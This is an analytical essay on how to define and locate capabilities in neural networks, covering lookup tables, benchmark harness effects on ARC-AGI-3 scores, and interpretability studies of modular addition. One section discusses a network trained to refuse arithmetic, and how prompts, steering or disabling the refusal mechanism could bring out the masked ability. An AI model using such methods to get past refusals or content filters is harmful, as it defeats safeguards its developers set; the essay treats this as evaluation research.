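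A similar machine could add ten-digit numbers by looking up the answers, but its table would need 10²⁰ entries, or more than 400 million terabytes. For numbers below 100, the table would need only 10,000 entries, which a fairly small network could memorise. Harding and Sharadin mention a similar case in practice, in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect, so its good score on them was little evidence that it could reason about causes.

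A complete table can add on the input–output definition and, perhaps surprisingly, on the conditional definition. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries but has memorised the vases in the test. They say he lacks the general ability because he would fail on a vase he had not seen. But if he had memorised every Ming vase, they think it would be fair to say that he can detect forgeries. By the same reasoning, a table with gaps lacks the general ability to add, though it has a more specific ability if it is used only where the missing sums do not arise. On the process definition, even the complete table cannot add, because no state in it fills the role of a carry.

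The process definition may be wrong about this. Many people share Block's view that a machine that looks up its replies is not intelligent, but adding is a more modest achievement. Someone who knows by heart that 7 + 8 = 15 can surely add 7 and 8, and the column method relies on a memorised table of single-digit sums. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) counts stored results as a legitimate part of a system, such as a chess engine's tables of the outcome of every position with only a few pieces left. For Sunehag, knowing how to solve a task means being able to produce a solution with limited work and limited outside information. Building a table is a different task from consulting it. On this view, the table of sums knows how to add, even though someone else worked out the sums in advance.

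The table differs from a method in that its entries are independent of one another. A misprint in one does not affect the rest, and a thousand correct entries are not in themselves a reason to trust the next one. But if a network uses one procedure for every sum, its successes on some sums are evidence about the others.

### A network that refuses

Developers train language models to refuse some requests. Suppose a network learned to add, and its developers then trained it to decline all arithmetic. It now scores zero on an ordinary addition test. On the input–output definition, it cannot add, unless the distribution of prompts includes some that get past the refusal. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability "latent" if prompting or steering (altering a model's activations while it runs) can bring it out, and "absent" if the model would need more training to acquire it. The refusing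 network's ability to add is probably latent, but we can establish this only by finding a prompt or steering method that brings it out.

The conditional definition suits this case better. A refusal is not an attempt to add, so the evaluator discards it and looks for prompts under which the network does try. Harding and Sharadin say something similar about content filters, separate programs that block a model's output. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output of a certain kind, the model and filter together could not produce such output, but the model would keep its general ability, which the filter merely masks.

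If the network refuses every prompt, there are no attempts to score. Taken literally, the conditional is then true, because no attempt at addition fails. It would also be true of a program that ignores its input and outputs random tokens, and Harding and Sharadin want their account to deny that such a program has interesting abilities. They partly recognise the problem, saying that a result is less reliable if the evaluator has discarded many outputs, and that if a model tries only on a narrow range of questions, it may be better to define success by its internal states. A network that never tries therefore has to be examined internally. A researcher could disable whatever produces the refusals and see whether correct sums appear. If the network works out the answer before refusing, the carries should be detectable even while it refuses.

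Looking for a prompt that brings out an ability carries the opposite risk, that the prompt will supply part of the answer. Harding and Sharadin allow any rule for turning a question into a prompt, including one that turns "23 + 34" into "Say 57." Their test for whether a model is trying excludes this case, since the best explanation of the output would be that the model is repeating a number. But a prompt that gave only the carries would be harder to classify, because the model would still have to add the columns. Sunehag addresses this by fixing in advance how much outside information the system may receive.

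### Which system can add?

Suppose next that a network sends every sum to a calculator program and copies out the result. The network alone fails the input–output definition because it produces no sums without the calculator, but the two together pass. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with the function that its weights and architecture compute, and treat everything around it, including any program that acts on its output, as background conditions. They require only that the model succeed under some set of background conditions, so a network with a calculator seems to count as able to add. This requirement gives a sensible result for the network that refuses, but a doubtful one here. They could reply that the network is only trying to repeat what the calculator returns. To test this, we would have to make the calculator give wrong answers, and it is unclear whether a broken calculator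 is one of the circumstances that matter.

Where a system is taken to end has affected benchmark results. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, and scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with people. A model plays through a harness, a program that passes it the state of the game and carries out its moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with another called the Provider Adapter.

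The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning available between moves and compresses long histories. The two headline figures also come from different reasoning effort settings. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At the setting that produced the 99.9%, it scored only 54.8% with the Standard harness. The harness mattered more than the effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than its best result with the Standard harness.

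OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in reporting a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also suggest a similar effect.

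Which of these scores measures Astra's capability depends on how we treat the harness. OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the 99.9% to Astra in a sentence that doesn't name a harness. Harding and Sharadin's definition partly supports this, because it treats the harness as a background condition and requires only that the model succeed under some such condition. On the input–output definition, Astra with one harness and Astra with the other are two systems, each with its own score. On Sunehag's account, the answer depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The saved reasoning is part of the input if we draw the boundary around the model alone, but a product of the system's own earlier work if we draw it around the whole workflow. Either boundary is reasonable, but claims about what "the model" can do, and comparisons between models, are ambiguous until we choose one.

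The process definition can sometimes settle where the system's boundary should be. If adding involves carrying, then the system that adds must include whatever holds the carries. Most people cannot add two ten-digit numbers in their heads but can do it on paper, writing the carries above the columns. The paper is then part of the system, though the person performs every step. When a network uses a calculator, the carries occur only in the calculator, so the calculator adds and the network has a different ability, using a calculator. Nobody has a definition of this kind for ARC-AGI-3, so it is hard to say whether remembering one's earlier reasoning is part of playing the games or a form of help. ARC Prize is clearer about a third set-up, in which Astra could write and run code and used it to build maze solvers and planners. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize describes the results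 as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### Which terms may appear in the role?

Kim requires a functional definition to relate the property to other properties "in the reduction base", not just to list its causes and effects. For a network, that base is its weights, activations and the causal relations among them. As Fazekas objected, a definition that uses terms from outside the base needs a further link to it.

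The input–output definition of adding meets the requirement, because the digits of the sum are also the network's inputs and outputs. "After the prompt 23+34=5, the token 7 gets the highest score" is already a statement about the base, and the ability to add is a pattern of such statements. The carries in the process definition also meet it, because we can define *c*ᵢ by the digits in the question and its effect by the digits in the answer.

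Harding and Sharadin's test replaces "trying", which is not a term of the base, with facts about which changes to a prompt alter the output. This works when someone can list the relevant and irrelevant changes, as with sums. They admit that for some capabilities, such as translating, any change to the input may be relevant, in which case the test has nothing to hold constant.

Words such as "reasoning" and "planning" are further from meeting the requirement. ARC Prize says that its games test planning, which it describes as finding a path from the current state to a goal. This does not yet tell us what to look for in a network, because paths and goals are not activations. The word "reasoning" is also ambiguous. Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, but that setting probably controls only some of what people mean by the word, so the score does not show that the games need no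 reasoning. To functionalize planning, we would have to say something like "a network plans if it has an internal state that changes when the goal moves and that fixes the next several actions." This may be a poor definition of planning, but a researcher could test it.

A definition may still use a psychological word at an intermediate step. Block notes in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists usually expect to be able to eliminate words for mental states, as Lewis did by replacing them with variables, but not words for inputs and outputs. Because the input and output words remain, they have to be terms that the base already contains.

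### When the whole network is the realizer

If we settle for the input–output definition, Kim's second step is to find a property of the network that leads from questions to correct answers. The complete set of weights in its architecture always qualifies, so this step requires no research and cannot fail. An opponent of reduction could also accept the result. Kim expected most emergentists to agree that two systems with exactly the same parts, arranged in exactly the same way, share all their other properties. An emergentist about adding would therefore readily agree that any copy of the weights can add.

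A smaller part of the network may also be enough, and researchers may find one by removing the rest. But the input–output definition does not guarantee that a smaller part exists, and gives no reason to prefer it to the whole. Kim's third step becomes almost as easy as the second, since we can calculate each answer from the weights. These calculations do not explain why nearly all the answers are correct, though. The conditional definition does not help much, because in its usual form it adds only further conditions on behaviour.

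On the process definition, the second step can fail. The network may have no states that occur exactly when there is a carry and that raise the next digit, so finding them would be a discovery. But under this definition, a network that got every sum right by another method would not be able to add, which sounds wrong and would reduce the number of networks that a single reduction could cover. The definition would also prevent anyone from discovering that networks that add use carries, because that would be true by definition.

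Kim thought that we partly decide which facts about a property define it, and he allowed us to "reconstrue" the property as well as construe it. The facts about a network don't settle which of these definitions to use. It seems best to keep the input–output definition for "can add", with a stated range and threshold and a clear boundary around the system, because tests measure input–output behavior and users rely on it. We can then define a narrower property, adding by carrying, by the process role. A network that has the narrower property also has the wider one, and we can say why its answers are correct. To show that a particular network adds by carrying, researchers must find *N*₁, *N*₂ and the rest among its activations, along with the weights that produce and use them.

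## Finding what realizes a capability in one network

In one of the most thorough searches for a realizer, Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and then worked out how it did so (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). Adding modulo 113 means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37, as on a clock with 113 hours. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. Its input is two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and it gives each of the 113 possible answers a score. Each number is a single token, so the input has no digits or columns, and the network adds without carrying.

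Kim's first step is unusually easy here. On the input–output definition, a network can add modulo 113 if it gives the right answer the highest score for every pair of numbers. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, so we can check them all. A lookup table with 12,769 entries would also meet this definition, and the network began by memorising part of such a table. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

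### Adding by rotation

The network represents each number as a point on a circle. It places the number *a* at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. Taking 113 steps of size *w* goes round the circle exactly *k* times and returns to the start, so 150 lands on the same point as 37. Adding the angles of two numbers therefore gives the point for the remainder when their sum is divided by 113.

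According to Nanda and colleagues, the network does this as follows:

1. The embedding, which is the set of weights that turns each token into a list of 128 numbers, supplies cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle. They rely on two identities from trigonometry: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
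3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*). This equals 1 if *c* is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.
4. The network does all this at several frequencies at once, and the score for *c* is a weighted sum of the results.

The same calculation modulo 5 is small enough to do by hand. Take 3 + 4, which is 7, or 2 modulo 5. With *k* = 1, each step is 72°, so 3 sits at 216° and 4 at 288°. The cosine and sine of 216° are −0.809 and −0.588, and those of 288° are 0.309 and −0.951. The identities give

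cos(total) = (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809

sin(total) = (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588

These are the cosine and sine of 144°, which is where 2 sits. The score for each *c* is then −0.809 cos(72°*c*) + 0.588 sin(72°*c*):

| *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The highest score goes to 2, and at no point does the calculation produce the number 7.

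Modulo 113, a single frequency would also pick out the right answer, but only by a small margin. The right answer would score 1, and the closest wrong answers, about 3° away on the circle, would score 0.998. The trained network uses five frequencies, *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5, and by my arithmetic the highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 places away on either side, would score about 2.6.

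### Testing the proposal

Nanda and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence of numbers into waves of different frequencies, to the embedding weights. They found only six frequencies of any significant size, five of which the later parts of the network also use. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each follow a simple formula in the waves of a single frequency, which accounts for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. The output weights use almost only ten directions in these activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

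These patterns could be by-products, so the researchers also intervened on the network. They measured the effects by the network's loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss is zero if the network always gives the right answer a probability of 1, and about 4.7 if it gives all 113 answers equal probability.

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
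| Keep only the parts of the neurons' activations that match the cosine and sine of the total angle | 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |

Three of these changes improved the network, which suggests that they removed mostly noise. The last one made it perform worse than random guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

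This completes much of Kim's second and third steps. The realizer is the set of weights that represents numbers as points on circles, adds the angles and converts the result into an answer. The trigonometry explains why the answers are right. The weakest part of the explanation is the multiplication in the second stage. Each neuron adds up its inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative, which is not an exact way to multiply. The evidence that the neurons multiply is that their combined activations closely fit the required products, with 93% to 98% of the variation explained, but Nanda and colleagues did not derive the products from the weights.

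They found broadly the same method in networks with other depths and moduli, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can produce different circuits.

Finding the realizer also depended on looking for the right kind of wave. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 113. Under the ordinary Fourier transform, such networks seem to use nearly every frequency, and earlier work had suggested that they multiply by some less interpretable method. But every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so one can multiply by adding exponents, as in 9 × 27 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵. When the transform is applied to the exponents instead, only a few frequencies remain, and the neurons fall into clusters much as they do for addition. A researcher who fails to find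 a realizer may therefore have described the network in unsuitable terms.

### What happened before the jump

Because they knew the network's method, Nanda and colleagues could track its growth during training with two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the scores, and it measures how well the network would do by rotation alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when only those frequencies are removed, and it measures how well the network would do without rotation.

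For the first 1,400 passes through the data, excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss. The network was memorising and made no use of the key frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it still answered the training sums correctly, but excluded loss rose, so its answers must have depended more and more on rotation. Restricted loss began to fall, while performance on the test sums hardly changed. The test loss dropped suddenly only after 9,400 passes. From then until about 14,000 passes, the weights shrank sharply and the network lost what it had memorised.

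The researchers attribute the change to weight decay, a training setting that constantly pushes weights towards zero. Weight decay favours rotation because it needs smaller weights than a memorised table. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks did not grok. Rotation was already present before the jump, but the memorised material interfered with it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on these experiments, describes this interference as noise that heavily hampers the general algorithm until the cleanup.

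### Two meanings of "emergent"

Machine-learning researchers call a capability emergent if it appears abruptly as networks get larger or train for longer. Grokking is a clear case, and Nanda and colleagues chose it for that reason. Kim calls a property emergent if it is irreducible, and on his model any property we cannot define by a causal role is irreducible. The ability to add modulo 113 appears abruptly, but it has a definition, a realizer and an explanation, so it isn't emergent in Kim's sense. If Kim is right about the way pain feels, that feeling would be emergent even if it had evolved gradually over millions of years.

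Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will come. This differs from the unpredictability that interested Kim, who asked whether a complete description of a system tells us what properties the system has. Given the weights after 14,000 passes, we can work out that the network adds, but nobody can yet predict when training will produce such weights.

Kim also held that a property is predictable from the parts even if deriving it takes a long and complicated calculation. By this standard, the network's answers were predictable from its weights before anyone knew about the rotations. So it seems that no capability we define purely by inputs and outputs could be emergent in Kim's sense, no matter how suddenly it appeared or how little anyone understood it.

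### The circuit and what surrounds it

After 9,000 passes, the network has most of the rotation circuit but still does badly on the test sums. This is a problem for the view that the ability to add is the circuit itself.

A useful distinction from the philosophy of mind is between the core realizer of a property and its total realizer. The core realizer is the part of a system that we most readily identify as crucial to the property. The total realizer is a state of the system that includes the core and is enough for the property. Robert Wilson's *Two Views of Realization* (2001) credits the distinction to Sydney Shoemaker, who pointed out that firing C-fibres are at best part of what realizes pain, because they have their usual effects only when other parts of the nervous system are active too. For a blood pressure of 120/80, the core might be clogged arteries and a strong heart, while the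 total realizer is a state of the whole circulatory system. Wilson also distinguishes background conditions, such as oxygen in the air, which the system needs but which are not states of it.

The rotation circuit is the core realizer of adding in the finished network. The total realizer also includes two attention heads that mainly amplify the embedded numbers, and the absence of any memorised table strong enough to outweigh the rotations. The background conditions include a computer to run the network and questions in the right format. After 9,000 passes, the network has something close to the core realizer but not the total one.

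The core realizer is therefore not the ability itself, since a network can have the core and still fail. The total realizer is a better candidate, but it could easily expand to include all the weights, and then we would have explained nothing. The interventions limit this expansion somewhat, because removing everything except the key frequencies did not harm performance, so much of what the network does is not needed for adding. But they changed activations and scores, not weights, so they do not show that the rotation circuit could run as a separate network. Wilson also notes that which part we single out as the core depends on our questions and background knowledge. Someone asking why the jump came so late might single out the memorised table.

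### Explaining a whole by its parts

The core and total realizers are both states of the network that does the addition. Kim's third step, as Endicott understands it, brings in the network's parts, which do not have the property we are explaining. Endicott's main example is water, which expands when it freezes. At low temperatures the bonds between molecules hold them in an open arrangement that takes up more room, but no single molecule expands.

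Endicott supports this with an imaginary machine that moves its arms. Suppose we ask how it does so and learn that a machine inside it moves the arms, and that this machine contains another that moves the arms. However many such machines we find, we still do not know whether the arms move by springs, by signals to a motor or in some other way. Similarly, "the network can add because it contains an addition circuit" may be true, but it does not explain how the circuit adds.

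The account of the rotation circuit avoids this problem. No neuron in the network adds modulo 113. A cluster of 44 neurons multiplies waves of frequency 14, and other clusters do the same at the other frequencies. Each of these tasks is simpler than modular addition, and we can use school trigonometry to check how they combine. The parts are less tangible than molecules, though. The output weights extract the cosine of a total angle from a pattern across many neurons. Calling such a pattern a part stretches the word, but only a little here, because most neurons work at only one frequency.

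### A formal test for an algorithm

Nanda and colleagues built their case from several kinds of evidence about one network, while causal abstraction is an attempt to state in general what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) define it in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. We write the algorithm as a graph of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and use a map to translate states of the network into states of the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if every state of the algorithm corresponds to some state of the network, and if intervening on the algorithm has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network.

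Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, such as copying a carry from a run on 27 + 35 into a run on 27 + 31. The algorithm predicts the resulting answer, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions for which the network gives that answer.

A variable need not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers often train an alignment map. This is an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. They swap those numbers between two runs, convert the list back into activations and let the network finish its computation. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which in effect rotate or reflect the space of activations.

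Causal abstraction resembles Kim's first two steps. The algorithm defines each variable by what sets it and what it affects, much as Lewis's formula defines pain, and the alignment map specifies which activations fill each role. Causal abstraction is stricter than Kim's bare definition in one respect, because it requires a whole set of roles to be filled together.

### How many explanations fit?

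Kim's second step is to find the realizers of a property. People who use causal abstraction tend to assume that a network has one algorithm to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to enumerate the possible explanations.

Their first example was a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. One can compute XOR in several ways, for example as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

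They looked for explanations in two ways. First, they tested the possible subnetworks and found 85 that still gave perfect answers with the rest of the network removed. For each, they counted the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, and found 536 on average, or 45,543 in all. Second, they started from two algorithms for XOR and searched the intact network for parts that could represent the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

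The problem was worse in larger networks. When the researchers increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s contained 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few small layers alone.

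These numbers probably overstate how many realizers there are. The subnetwork search tests what a piece of the network can do without the rest, whereas Kim's definition concerns what causes the output in the intact system. A subnetwork could pass the test without helping to cause the intact network's output. XOR also imposes very few constraints, because it has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of interpretations fell, at least up to four gates. A network that must give the right one of 113 answers for each of 12,769 inputs might leave room for fewer rival explanations, but nobody can enumerate all the circuits in a network with 512 neurons.

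The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they come from interventions on the intact network. One response is that two of them may both be correct. Nothing in Kim's model prevents the same activations from filling two roles, so a network could compute XOR in both ways at once, with internal states that have the causes and effects each algorithm requires. Méloux and colleagues would count these explanations as incompatible because they attribute different computations to the network. On either view, a process definition tells us less about a network than it seems to if the same network can satisfy several such definitions.

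Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may serve equally well if we want them only to predict and control a network. They cite a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues argued that interventions can activate pathways a network does not normally use, and so misrepresent how it works. Wu and colleagues replied that explanations obtained this way still meet the goals of prediction and control. Someone who claims, with Kim, that a capability *is* its realizer cannot give that answer, because the claim needs a definite thing for the capability to be identical with. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help much either, since simplicity did not single one out in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that would have to account for the parts an explanation leaves out, and they leave open whether a unique explanation is achievable.

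### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter and colleagues proved that if we allow any invertible alignment map, however complicated, then under certain assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that each layer's activations preserve all the information in the input, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activations that would produce it. Both seem to hold approximately for real networks.

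If the activations contain the whole input, a complicated enough map can recover it, compute what the algorithm would output after an intervention, and produce activations that make the network output that answer. The network then only outputs an answer that the map has computed.

Their experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. One task was to complete a sentence with the right name. For example, if Juana and Kristi find something and Kristi gives it to the other person, the right name is Juana. The researchers tested a simple algorithm for this task on language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. With a complicated map, they got perfect interchange intervention accuracy even on untrained models, whose weights were random. They also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with trained models too small to have learned the task. On a different task, judging whether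 two pairs of items match, they got more than 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a randomly initialised network.

Putnam argued similarly in 1988 that every ordinary open system realizes every finite automaton, because we can always pair its successive states with the automaton's. Many philosophers replied that to realize an automaton, a system must also behave as the automaton would in circumstances that did not arise. Interchange interventions test a network in such circumstances, but Sutter and colleagues show that passing these tests is not enough if we place no limits on the map between the network's states and the algorithm's.

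Sutter and colleagues offer part of an answer. Their proof shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from examples in a form that works on new ones. When they tested the maps for the name task on names that had not appeared in training, accuracy was low. The theorem also does not apply to linear maps. In the largest language model, a linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training. They were inclined to take this as support for linear maps but could not justify that formally, and some linear maps scored higher than the network itself, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think that the network represents the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to trade off a map's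 accuracy against its complexity, with no principled rule for doing so.

Kim's third step gives another reason to reject the more extravagant maps. For an untrained language model, any account of how the supposed realizer produced the right name would have to describe the map, which is not part of the model. The rotation circuit needs no such addition, because its ten directions are linear and the network's own output weights read the total angle from them. Removing the rotations destroys the network's ability to add.

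### When a network has a spare

If an ability disappears when a part is removed, that is good evidence that the part is involved. But an ability can also survive the removal of a part that normally contributes to it. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. When they disabled the attention heads that normally supply the name, other heads that usually contribute little made up for much of the loss. An experimenter who looked only at the model's answers would have underestimated the role of the disabled heads.

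Such cases resemble the philosophers' example of an assassin whose backup will fire only if the assassin misses. The assassin's shot kills the victim, even though the victim would have died without it. Similarly, under Kim's definition, the usual heads are the realizer as long as they are intact, because they actually cause the right name to appear. Once they are gone, the backup heads fill the role.

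The five frequencies in the addition network, by contrast, are better described as parts of one realizer than as five alternatives. Each carries enough information to identify the right answer, but the margin at any one frequency is tiny, and removing any of the five made the network noticeably worse.

The same network had two realizers earlier in its training. After 5,000 passes, for example, it could answer the training sums partly from memory and partly by rotation, and the rising excluded loss showed how the balance between them was changing. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats the memorising and generalising circuits as the only two families that matter for the loss on this task, although it adds that many different circuits can implement the same algorithm. If we define the capability as answering the training sums, the network had it throughout, but the realizer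 changed.

Kim's model can accommodate this because it lets us look for realizers one occasion at a time. The realizer on the first thousand passes can differ from the realizer at the end, and in between it can be a mixture of both. It is less clear what to say about the ability itself, which does not belong to any particular occasion. Jessica Wilson (2024), in *Replies*, notes that reductionists most commonly deal with multiple realizers by identifying the higher-level property with a disjunction of them. Here the disjunction would be the memorised table or the rotation circuit. Fodor's complaint about "wildly disjunctive" descriptions has little force against a list of two. A researcher could test whether the list is complete by disabling both and checking whether the network can still answer the training sums.

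## One task, several mechanisms: modular addition

Kim's model allows one causal role to have different realizers in different systems, but only experiments can show whether trained networks differ in this way. Modular addition is a good test because researchers have trained thousands of networks on it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs. Some of the networks added by rotation, like the one Nanda and colleagues analyzed, a procedure Zhong and colleagues named the Clock. Others learned a different procedure, the Pizza, from the same data. Both kinds of network got all the remaining pairs right.

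### Adding angles or averaging points

Both procedures begin by placing the numbers on a circle. On an ordinary clock face, the Clock adds 2 and 4 by adding their angles, 60° and 120°, to get 180°, the position of 6.

The Pizza finds the midpoint between 2 and 4, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 3. The midpoint between 1 and 5, which also add up to 6, lies in the same direction but nearer the centre. The numbers 8 and 10 add up to 18, which is 6 on a clock, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. Every pair that adds up to 6 has its midpoint on the line through 3 and 9, and every other sum has its own line. These lines divide the disc into slices, and the network only has to compute which slice the midpoint is in.

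In symbols, with *w* = 2π*k*/59 for frequency *k*, the midpoint of *a* and *b* is

cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2)).

The midpoint's direction gives half the total angle, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The network still has to double the angle and treat opposite slices alike. It can do both with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*. The two expressions are equal when *t* is a multiple of 45° and differ by at most about 0.17 in between. In one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined weight by weight, 44 neurons together did this for a single circle, and their combined output followed the required curve closely.

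The difference matters because networks can perform some operations more easily than others. Two neurons that output zero for a negative total and leave a positive total unchanged can compute an absolute value, because |*x*| is the output for *x* plus the output for −*x*. The Clock needs multiplication instead. Zhong and colleagues think a network does this with its attention heads, which multiply what they read from a position by a weight that depends on the input.

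At a single frequency, the two procedures give a possible answer *c* these scores:

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. With modulus 59 and frequency 1, it is about 0.99 when *a* and *b* differ by 2, but about 0.03 when they differ by 29 and are almost opposite each other on the circle. The corresponding factor in the Clock is always 1. The right answer still gets the highest score in the Pizza, but its lead over the nearest rival shrinks. When the difference is 29, the lead is only 0.00015, compared with 0.0057 in the Clock, so a little noise could reverse the order. The Pizza fails when two numbers are exactly opposite each other, as some are on a clock face. For example, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums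 are 8 and 10.

### How several circles compensate

A Pizza network avoids this by using several frequencies, since two numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The main Pizza network in the paper had three important circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The table gives the factor |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| on each circle for a few values of *a*−*b*. Each total is the right answer's score if all three circles count equally. I added the factors before rounding.

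| Difference | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.09 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| 29 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

Each circle nearly fails for some difference, but no two fail for the same one. Zhong and colleagues tested this by cutting the embeddings down to one circle at a time. With one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain differences. With three circles, it was 91.4%. A Clock network kept 100% accuracy with three circles, and with one circle its accuracy did not depend on the difference.

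The Pizza network also had a second set of circles, each at double the frequency of one of the main three. Doubling the frequency turns half a circle into a full one, so numbers opposite each other on the main circle are neighbours on the second. The second circle adds −cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)) × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) to the score of *c*, where *w* is the main circle's frequency. It therefore helps most where the main circle is weakest. By the end of training it contributed little, and the network still had 99.7% accuracy after all three extra circles were removed. Zhong and colleagues suspect that it was useful early on and that weight decay later pruned it. In an unfinished network, removing the extra circle cut accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%.

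### What decides between them

To see which networks use which procedure, Zhong and colleagues needed to classify them automatically. They defined two measures:

- *Distance irrelevance* uses the score that the network gives the right answer. It is the typical spread of this score among pairs with the same difference *a*−*b*, divided by its spread over all pairs. A low value means that the score depends mostly on the difference, as in the Pizza. The main Pizza network had a value of 0.17 and the main Clock network 0.85.
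- *Gradient symmetricity* compares the effect on a score of a small change to the first number's embedding with the effect of the same change to the second's. In the Pizza, the network adds the embeddings before it does anything else, so the effects are the same and the value is close to 1. In the Clock, the effect of changing one number depends on the other. The two networks scored 99.37% and 33.36%.

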